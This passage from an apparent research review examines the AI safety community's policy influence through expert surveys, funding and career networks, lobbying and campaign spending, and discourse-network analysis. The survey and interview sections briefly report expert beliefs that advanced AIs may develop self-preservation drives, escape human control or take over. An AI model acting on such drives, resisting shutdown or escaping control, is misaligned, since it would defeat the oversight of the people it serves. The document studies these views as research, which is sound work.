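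Such criticism is fairly credible because the speakers had little to gain from it. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, the safety organisation that published the interviews, said the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Comments like this show that some senior members have doubts, which would be hard for an outsider to show from published papers.

The interviews cannot show how common the doubts are. McLean chose people partly for variety and partly because he could reach them, and everyone he asked took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, was available, although several interviewees criticised it. McLean also warns that when nine people raise a point, the other eight may simply not have discussed it.

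Who takes part in a survey can greatly change its results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who came to a discussion of AI risk at Harvard. Before the discussion, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The questions were worded slightly differently and the field had changed since 2023, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

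Insiders are also poor judges of their own influence. An adviser knows what they told a minister but rarely knows who else the minister heard from, or whether the decision had already been made. Motives are even harder to judge. Richard Ngo, one of McLean's interviewees, pointed out that outsiders struggle to tell whether to trust a group's stated reasons when its actions look the same as deliberate power-seeking. Similarly, Wei's interviewees could describe a lobbyist's argument first-hand but had to guess whether the company believed it.

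### Values, causes and policy aims

A shared concern about catastrophe is the easiest of Haas's four features to find, and it extends well beyond the community. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate experience of AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Their beliefs about causes fell into two clusters, one in which AI is a tool that people can control and another in which it is an agent that may escape control.

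The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
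| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers in the survey differed sharply from other respondents on whether people could switch a dangerous system off, but only slightly on whether such a system would want to preserve itself. These averages are weak evidence that safety researchers are a group with distinct beliefs, because they made up about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Only one in ten of those invited responded.

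The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. About 63% of the sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like survival and resources. Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. Better explanations might help, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the concepts, and the safety researchers were in turn less familiar with some concepts from ordinary machine learning.

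McLean's interviewees partly agreed about the causes of AI risk. Seven accepted some version of the standard story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others were more worried about extreme inequality or the slow decay of human institutions. They disagreed more about policy. Three opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development and one supported it. One criticised another safety organisation for attacking companies' frontier safety policies as too weak.

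On policy, the AI safety community as a whole does not fit Haas's definition well. Nearly everyone in it wants governments or companies to test dangerous models, but, as Gleave noted, so do many people in AI ethics. A smaller group, such as the specialists who design tests for dangerous capabilities, may fit much better because its members have a narrower aim and can check each other's results.

### Tests of truth or shared concern?

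Haas also required agreement on how to judge claims. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report on an experiment with 22 specialists and experienced forecasters who disagreed about the danger. The concerned side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither side changed its estimate much. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

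The two sides could agree on a procedure but could find almost nothing that would settle the main issue soon, partly because nobody can test human extinction experimentally. This makes it hard to apply Haas's prediction, that experts will withdraw their advice if their causal beliefs fail, to the largest claims.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers of a wider panel in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. But when asked how soon a major government would restrict the release of a model, they disagreed about what Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model implied. Some took it as a sign that AI had reached the dangerous threshold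 and governments would soon act, while others thought that voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary.

The evidence of shared standards is better on smaller questions. The panel's organisers had defined in advance what would count as a government restricting a release. When the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, the organisers ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released. In 2025, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that an earlier report on the panel had presented answers to one question as plain probabilities, although the question had asked what share of panellists would choose a given description of AI in 2030. The institute corrected the report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

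People who shared only a worry would have had no reason to fix such a mistake. Newer members may not all work to the same standard. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the same forum, describes newcomers who are confused by the arguments but leave believing the conclusions. The post also considers whether this matters much, since such people might still do useful work. It matters for a group whose influence depends on expertise, because officials may count these recruits' views as additional informed opinions.

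### The charge of insularity

If members of the community mostly check each other's work, they may share mistakes as well as standards. Transformer, whose main funder also supports much of the field, describes funders and researchers who live, work and socialise in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. McLean's interviewees complained about jargon, neglect of the social sciences, and research posted on forums without academic review.

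One reply from members is that outsiders kept them out first. For years most academics treated the field as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger of the University of Montreal, so its early researchers had few others to talk to. Evan Hubinger told McLean that the field used to rely on theory because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Now that there are, he thinks the best work is all empirical. This is some evidence that members change their methods when circumstances allow.

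Frazier argues that the community is too varied to dismiss as insular. Its members live in many countries, and some of them build AI and could lose money from strict rules. That answers the suspicion that they share a nationality or a financial interest, but not the worry about double counting, because a lawyer in London and an engineer in California may have formed their views from the same few writers.

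The most practical reply is that academic publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Academic review in computer science is also unreliable, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. These are good reasons to publish on a forum first, but weaker reasons not to seek outside criticism, since a sceptical specialist could read a forum post within days. Krueger says one explanation he hears from colleagues who avoid academic venues is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them.

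## Funding and careers that link the groups

Grants, jobs and board seats leave written records, so a researcher can map who pays or employs whom without relying on insiders' memories. One way is to make a table with a row for each person and a column for each organisation, and put a 1 wherever the person has worked for the organisation or sat on its board. Two organisations are linked if anyone has a 1 in both columns. The researcher can then add grants to the map as arrows from funder to recipient, each labelled with an amount and a date.

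A map like this can make a network look more tightly connected than it is. Jason Matheny appears several times in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Politico published in October 2023. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), served in the Biden White House, and then became head of RAND, a large policy research organisation. In September 2023 he also joined a trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. His career alone adds six ties to the map, one for each pair of these four organisations. But he had left CSET and the White House before he joined the trust, so a map without dates would link CSET to Anthropic through someone who never worked for both at the same time.

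A grant shows that a funder wanted some work done and that the recipient agreed to do it, but not whether the recipient would have said the same things without the money. Someone who changes jobs may have left because they disagreed with their employer. Board members get information and a vote, but outsiders rarely learn how they voted. Campaign spending is weaker evidence of a relationship than any of these, because a group can spend millions on a candidate who never asked for help.

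### The Horizon fellowships

Politico focused mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays technology specialists to work temporarily in government offices and think tanks. A 1970 law lets non-profits cover such salaries. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

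By October 2023 Horizon was funding more than a dozen AI fellows. The three senators who led the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the departments of defence, homeland security and state, on two congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET.

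Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy, which funded the fellows, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. One of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract Congress from bias and misinformation, and that licensing would entrench the few companies able to get a licence.

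Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme had no particular policy goals, did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct them to particular offices. He didn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had taken no active role in screening or placing fellows. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that applicants did not need to hold any particular worldview.

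The licensing proposal fits poorly with the theory that the network served the companies, because the two companies with the closest links to the funder disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". By December 2026 Congress had not passed a licensing law.

Raji's worry about attention has more support. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, said he had shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff. That month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. RAND said the money had no bearing on its recommendations. Alstott later testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But Politico describes Alstott as a well-known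 effective altruist, so he may well have held his views before the grant.

The Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper generally unfriendly to the Biden administration and to this network, later published *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article reports that Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It also counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has recruited fellows too.

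Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour keeping such chips from China, but Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. A source close to Horizon told the paper that fellows disagree about both export controls and effective altruism. Some have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments, which suggests that funders are not paying for a single message.

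### From Georgetown to the White House

While at the White House, Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET to help with AI policy, according to records obtained under freedom of information law and cited in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

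Buchanan helped design the restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the new administration to keep them. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that this kind of hiring let large AI companies shape policy from inside the government. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

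The article's documents do not fully support its headline. They show who hired Buchanan and who paid him, but they do not show any donor asking for export controls. Anthropic's letter came after he had done the work, and national security hawks wanted the same restrictions for their own reasons. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. The Trump administration later rescinded the chip rule. One might expect that of a policy that depended on a few sympathetic officials, though Banks's bill suggests that the idea still had supporters in Congress.

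Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from it personally, but his charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so critics are unlikely to be satisfied.

### The British taskforce

In 2023 the British government created a Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of its AI Safety Institute. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, looked into the taskforce members' interests. Byline Times published the results in *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an article openly hostile to effective altruism.

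Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, a company he had co-founded. Its investors included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received about $10 million from Google since 2016. David Krueger, one of two expert researchers on the Taskforce, had helped the same institute get a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy and had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Paul Christiano was working at OpenAI and advising Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI.

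The Taskforce said all its appointments would comply with the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. The department didn't explain what that meant in practice, or say whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

Some of these ties are more worrying than others. Clifford's is the most direct, since Hassabis ran one of the companies whose models the government wanted to examine. Google's money seems to have had little effect on Bengio, who in 2023 signed a call for a pause in training the largest models, including Google's. Krueger's funding suggests shared convictions more than service to a company. Byline Times does not identify any decision that these interests affected. A public register of each member's shareholdings, grants and past employers would have cost little and answered many of Byline Times's questions.

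### Sixty people and forty organisations

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps the careers of leading figures at AI companies. It connects about 60 named people to around 40 organisations through jobs, research collaborations and investments. OpenAI is at the centre, with more arrivals and departures than any other organisation, and many of its early researchers came from Google Brain, an older laboratory.

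A group of senior researchers left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 to start Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. Jan Leike, who had led research at OpenAI on controlling highly capable systems, left in May 2024, said publicly that safety had fallen behind product work, and joined Anthropic. In these cases people seem to have chosen colleagues who already agreed with them (homophily) rather than being persuaded by colleagues after they moved.

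Fletcher and Khan suspect that the small labour market makes companies' habits converge, including how they evaluate models and talk about safety. This is plausible and would help explain why several companies' frontier safety policies look alike, but the map can't confirm it. Fletcher and Khan chose people who held leading roles at prominent companies, so considerable overlap was almost certain. They also call the network dense without comparing it with the leadership of another young industry, such as biotechnology.

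The map has further limits as a guide to policy. It mostly covers company founders and engineers, and includes little about the officials and advocates who write rules. It also counts different kinds of ties together. An organisation can gain a line by employing one person for four years or by investing in a start-up, though the employer probably had far more chance to shape how someone thinks.

### What companies spend on lobbying

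Critics of Open Philanthropy often compare it with an industry lobby, and the industry has a large lobby of its own. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from Stretton's organisation, POGO, puts federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings give a lower total of $5.79 million ($2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods, which also make the companies hard to compare. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

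The companies do not all want the same thing. Anthropic's filing covers export controls, child safety and a bill to shift electricity costs from households to data centres. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. A rising lobbying total shows that Washington matters more to the companies, but not whether they want more oversight or less.

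The biggest technology companies and associations declare €73 million a year for lobbying in Brussels, ahead of finance at €66.75 million and energy at €52 million (LobbyControl, *Lobby League 2026*, 2026). Meta declares €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million (Pisonero Hernández, *Tech giants top lobbying spending*). The €73 million includes only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, reports an October 2025 estimate of €151 million a year for the whole industry. Both totals cover lobbying on all issues, not only AI. They also rely on a register that companies have no legal duty to join and that lacks effective sanctions, as Freund (2026), a member of the European Parliament, points out.

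*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, traces technology companies' funding to think tanks, consultancies and associations that claim to speak for small businesses. It also examines the EU expert group that Belfield cited as an example of influence through knowledge. SOMO counted 56 members, 37 of whom represented the technology industry, while Belfield counted 52 members in total. SOMO thinks this industry presence helps to explain why the AI Act leaves important details to private standards bodies, where industry has strong influence. The finished Act still imposed legal duties covering the companies' largest models, although several of the companies had lobbied against them.

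One of the funded think tanks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without the money. SOMO replies that this may be true, but that companies choose to fund organisations whose analysis helps them. One of Wei's interviewees made the same point about academics. The argument applies equally to Open Philanthropy's funding of CSET.

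### Campaign money in 2026

In the 2026 congressional elections, AI money also went directly into campaigns, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light national rules in place of state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic pledged $20 million in February to a rival network, Public First, which supports stricter oversight, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported. The companies say they are independent of these groups.

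Official filings can mislead readers who don't add up all the branches of a network. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission for January to March, shows $25.2 million received and $51.1 million in hand. Public First's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows only $4.9 million received by the end of June. But its sister organisation, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic barred the use of some of its donations for elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Both networks also include groups that keep some or all of their donors secret.

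| Money | Amount | Period | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, on risks from AI | Over $330m | All years to October 2023 | Covers much more than policy work |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, lobbying in Washington | About $7.5m | July to September 2026 | Filings add up to $5.79m |
| Biggest technology lobbyists in Brussels | €73m | One year, declared in 2026 | All issues, not only AI |
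| Public First, on elections | Over $63m | 2026 elections | The group's own figure |
| Leading the Future, on elections | At least $54m | 2026 elections | Many recipients in safe seats |

The first figure comes from Matsakis (2023), *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, and the last two from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The amounts cover different periods and activities, so we can't use them to tell which side has more money. But they show that by 2026 the advocates of stricter rules were no longer poorly funded compared with their opponents, at least in elections, and that much of their money came from an AI company.

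The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Many people still took his loss as proof of what industry money can do. The victory also hurt the winning side, because OpenAI's employees objected strongly and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million.

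Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and at least 41 won. Public First backed 17, and 10 won. These win rates are a poor measure of influence, because a group that backs safe incumbents will nearly always pick winners. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge.

Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he later supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, wants federal guardrails. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for, and counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies and executives ahead of the elections.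 Donalds's position doesn't fit that argument well. But a donor may only want a hearing, or help in blocking a bill, which is much easier than passing one. Politicians who received no money may also keep quiet about AI after seeing what happened to Bores.

### Too few organisations?

Leicht, who is sympathetic to AI safety, argues in *The Flood* that its advocates in Washington depend on a handful of organisations with much the same tactics. Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich soon as their employers go public. Many will want to spend money on policy but will find few organisations to fund. The largest groups attract donors because they have connections and a track record, and the donations then give them more of both.

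Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strongest state laws on advanced AI into federal law and given the US testing office more money and authority. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which has links to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan.

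According to Leicht, the groups believe they will get a better deal if they wait. They also depend on an alliance with unions, child safety campaigners and populists, who would not trade state laws for rules on advanced models. A politician who wants some other compromise may conclude that even safety advocates will punish them for proposing it.

Leicht admits to liking the draft and thinks it would probably have failed anyway. One dispute is weak evidence that a few groups monopolise a field, and refusing a bad bargain can be good judgement. Still, the argument is useful because ten groups with the same donors and allies may offer politicians only one strategy, a weakness that counting organisations would not reveal.

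The episode leaves unclear whether the groups are independent of companies. They turned down something industry wanted, which counts against the idea that they serve AI companies in general. But Anthropic, Public First's largest known donor, supports tougher state laws, as the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported. ARI's position was therefore close to one company's and far from others'. According to Matsakis, ARI's founder was funding it himself when it started in 2023, so its support for regulation is older than Anthropic's donations to the network.

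### Buying views, backing them or filling a gap

Funders could have paid people to adopt these policy positions, supported people who already held them, or paid for expertise that government lacked. The evidence is strongest for the second explanation. Alstott and the founders of Anthropic appear to have held their views before they received the money or took the new job, and nobody has documented a grantee changing their mind to please a funder.

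Both supporters and critics told Politico that Congress had too few staff who understood technology, and the Senate Commerce Committee later hired its fellow permanently. But a funder that fills such a shortage also influences which experts are available. Even if every fellow is sincere, an office that would have welcomed any competent specialist may get one who worries about extinction, because those are the specialists the funder's friends know. Civil rights groups had far less money to send their own specialists.

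Horizon could help separate the fellowship's effect on people's views from the effect of who chooses to apply by comparing its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Suppose that two years later 60% of the fellows rank catastrophe as AI's most serious risk, compared with 55% of the applicants who narrowly missed out and 30% of similar technologists who never applied. The fellowship would then account for about 5 points of the 30-point gap between fellows and non-applicants, and existing differences between applicants and non-applicants would account for the other 25.

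Researchers could also compare the congressional offices that host fellows with similar offices that don't. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund technology fellows in Congress. If offices with any technical fellow wrote more and better AI bills than similar offices without one, expertise would be the likely reason. If only Horizon's hosts began to focus on catastrophic risks, the program that supplied the fellow would matter. Researchers would need to know what each office had planned before its fellow arrived, since a senator already worried about catastrophe may ask for a fellow who shares the worry.

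To find out whether funding changes recipients' policy positions, researchers would need dated statements from before and after each grant, and a list of the applicants whom funders rejected. In Congress, they could also use votes. The members elected in November take their seats in January 2027. If Congress votes on overriding state AI laws, researchers could check whether members whom Leading the Future supported vote differently from colleagues with similar districts and similar earlier statements.

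## Statements and citations: who shares which ideas about AI policy

Two people paid by the same organisation may want opposite things from government, so a map of grants and jobs can't show who agrees with whom. To find that out, researchers read speeches, consultation responses, laws and the footnotes of official reports. These texts cover far more organisations than any list of grants, and most are dated.

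### From statements to a network

Discourse network analysis turns a debate into a map of agreement. Leifeld and Haunss, in *A Comparison between Political Claims Analysis and Discourse Network Analysis*, introduced it with a study of the EU's dispute over software patents, and Leifeld, in *Discourse Network Analysis*, explains how it works. A researcher goes through the texts and marks every passage in which someone takes a position on a proposal. Each entry records the speaker, the organisation, the date, the proposal, and whether the speaker is for or against it. Suppose three actors' statements come out like this:

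| Actor | Testing before release | Licences for developers | Bias audits of hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | For | Against | Against |
| Evaluator | For | For | No statement |
| Civil rights group | For | For | For |

The researcher then links actors who take the same position. The company agrees with each of the others once, on testing, while the evaluator and the civil rights group agree twice. Disagreements can form a second network. The company disagrees with the evaluator once and with the civil rights group twice, and the other two never disagree. Subtracting disagreements from agreements gives 0 for the company and the evaluator, −1 for the company and the civil rights group, and 2 for the evaluator and the civil rights group. The last two form a cluster that doesn't include the company.

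Actors who state more positions will agree with more people for that reason alone. One correction divides the number of positions two actors share by the average number they took. The evaluator took two positions and the civil rights group took three, including both of the evaluator's, so their tie is 2/2.5, or 0.8. The company and the civil rights group took three each and share one, so their tie is 1/3, or 0.33.

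When a network has hundreds of actors, researchers use software to find groups whose members have many ties to each other and few to outsiders. *Between welcome culture and border fence* (2021) prepares German newspaper reports on refugees for this kind of analysis. It defines a discourse coalition as the network of actors who make the same claims, which is looser than Hajer's definition, which also covers practices.

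The result depends heavily on how the researcher coded the statements. If the researcher had noted only which subjects each actor raised, not which side they took, the company and the civil rights group would have shared all three subjects and looked like the closest pair, although they disagree most. If the researcher had split "testing" into tests for hacking and tests for bias, the company and the group might have had nothing in common.

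### What Germans connected with AI

Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, applied the method to Germany from November 2017 to November 2019, the year before and the year after the government adopted its national AI strategy. They coded 6,421 statements by hand: 2,081 from parliamentary debates, 3,762 from a government consultation and 578 from two national newspapers. For each statement, they recorded the speaker, the organisation and the policy subject the speaker connected with AI, such as health or crime. They didn't code support or opposition, so their maps show who linked AI to the same subjects, and opponents can appear side by side.

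Every party in parliament connected AI with technology and commerce, and also raised the subjects it was already known for. The Greens talked about the environment and transport, the far-right AfD about crime, and the Left about civil rights and welfare. In the newspapers, the health ministry talked only about health and the transport ministry only about transport, while the chancellery and the labour and economics ministries covered more subjects. In the consultation, companies, business associations and scientists all connected technology with commerce, but business and citizens' groups mostly discussed different subjects.

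Lemke and colleagues conclude that the debate was fragmented. Few people seem to have agreed on what problem AI policy was supposed to solve, and such agreement is an early requirement for either an epistemic community or an advocacy coalition. But their data end three years before ChatGPT, and a survey of the whole national debate could easily miss a small group of specialists with a common view.

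They also counted words in 4,038 documents and compared the subjects that came up with those in the strategy. The match was very close for the consultation (a correlation of 0.9), weaker for the newspapers (0.77) and weakest for parliament (0.51). Respondents to the consultation were commenting on parts of the planned strategy, so they would have talked about its subjects anyway. The close match therefore doesn't show that the government listened to the businesses and scientists who were so active in the consultation.

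### What companies and others asked of the EU

In 2020 the European Commission asked the public about a White Paper that set out options for what became the AI Act. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses, leaving out private citizens, anonymous respondents and those from outside the EU. Respondents rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, and six possible legal requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The table gives the estimated average ratings.

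| Respondents | Number | Worries about AI | Legal requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted laxer rules, but they still wanted rules. The gap was wider in countries with a stronger AI industry. Businesses' estimated score for legal requirements was about 4.4 where the industry was weakest and 4.1 where it was strongest. This pattern is consistent with commercial interest shaping what companies ask for, but the scores don't measure whether companies got what they asked for.

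The high scores are weaker evidence of support than they appear. The questionnaire asked whether requirements were important, not what respondents would give up for them, and few organisations will tell a government that human oversight doesn't matter. Their written comments differed more. A computer industry association warned that strict liability would have a "chilling effect on innovation". PICUM, a Brussels NGO that works on behalf of undocumented migrants, wanted a trusted outsider to check compliance instead of self-regulation. So outside checks on AI already had a supporter that was concerned about policing and immigration control rather than catastrophe.

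*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, uses 326 position papers from the same consultation. Lake wrote rules that assign a sentence to a theme, such as fundamental rights or regulatory burden, when it contains certain wording. About 9% of sentences matched. A standard algorithm then sorted the papers into six clusters by how much of their argument went to each theme. Five clusters centred on rights, industry's compliance concerns, technical governance, innovation and medical safety, and the sixth contained a mixture of themes.

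Different types of organisation shared clusters in Lake's data. The largest cluster, technical governance, included companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities that mostly took regulation for granted and argued about standards, certification and risk assessment. A difference in method may explain why Tallberg and colleagues found a divide between business and the rest. They grouped respondents by type and then compared their answers, whereas Lake grouped them by argument and then looked at their type. Type still mattered in Lake's data, since companies and business associations made up about 70% of the industry cluster.

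Lake had to choose the number of clusters, because the algorithm produces the number the researcher sets. Five clusters gave almost the same picture as six, and the borders between them were not sharp. Müller-Perron, in *The Dynamics of AI Policymaking in the US*, examines only two coalitions under President Biden, one wanting minimal regulation and the other stricter controls. American politics may be more polarised, but a study limited to two coalitions could not have found six. Lake also warns that the clusters are not alliances, since their members may never have coordinated.

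The thesis then compares each cluster's profile with the White Paper and with the final Act of 2024. The measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two texts cover the same themes in the same proportions and 0 when they have no theme in common. From the White Paper to the Act, similarity fell most for the industry and innovation clusters and least for technical governance. Lake's explanation is that lawmaking filters out ideas that can't become articles in a law, such as a wish for European leadership in AI, and leaves those that can, such as a demand for conformity checks.

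This does not show that industry lost. A law has to say who must do what, so its text will be closer to papers about governance than a discussion paper's would be, whoever lobbied for it. If a company gets a clause removed, the final text also contains nothing for Lake's method to match. And the Act leaves many details to standards bodies, where SOMO thinks industry is strongest, and to a later Code of Practice.

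Politicians' statements can also stay the same while the law changes. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the European Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (CAIS, 2026) reports that the stories members told about AI barely changed in that time, even after ChatGPT appeared. Yet in those years negotiators added duties for general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's original proposal. This is probably consistent with Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's theory.

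### "Safety" in three sets of documents

People who use the same word may mean different things by it. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They moved a 15-word window through each set of texts, one word at a time, and counted how often each pair of terms appeared in it together. They scored each pair by how much more often this happened than chance would predict. A score of 0 means the terms appear together no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means neither term ever appears without the other.

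The term most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American texts (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.24), although the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang infer that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They think the three are governing different things under the same name, which would make international agreement on "AI safety" much less substantive than it sounds.

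The American result is very fragile. A word that occurs once falls inside 15 successive windows, and "robustness", the top American association, appears in exactly 15, so its ranking seems to come from a single use. "Reliability", the runner-up, also appears in just 15. "Harm" appears in 657 windows, 147 of which also contain "safety". Its score is lower (0.18), but it is a much better guide to how American officials used "safety", and it sounds less like engineering. The texts also include President Biden's 2023 order, which has since been revoked.

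The EU association rests on far more text, with "health" in 975 windows and "safety" in 715 of those. Much of that probably comes from the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which recurs throughout the AI Act. But the phrase reflects the Act's origins in product law, so the European part of the argument is reasonably convincing. To show that officials mean different things by safety, though, someone would have to compare what they test for and which results make them act.

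### Whose research governments cite

A citation in an official document is a more specific link than a shared word, because it names a work that officials relied on, or said they relied on. Most large studies use Overton, a database of policy documents and their references. *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) uses it to study AI policy documents. The number of these documents has risen sharply since 2018, with the United States, the EU and intergovernmental bodies in the lead. The research they cite comes largely from prestigious journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and the United States is its main producer and funder.

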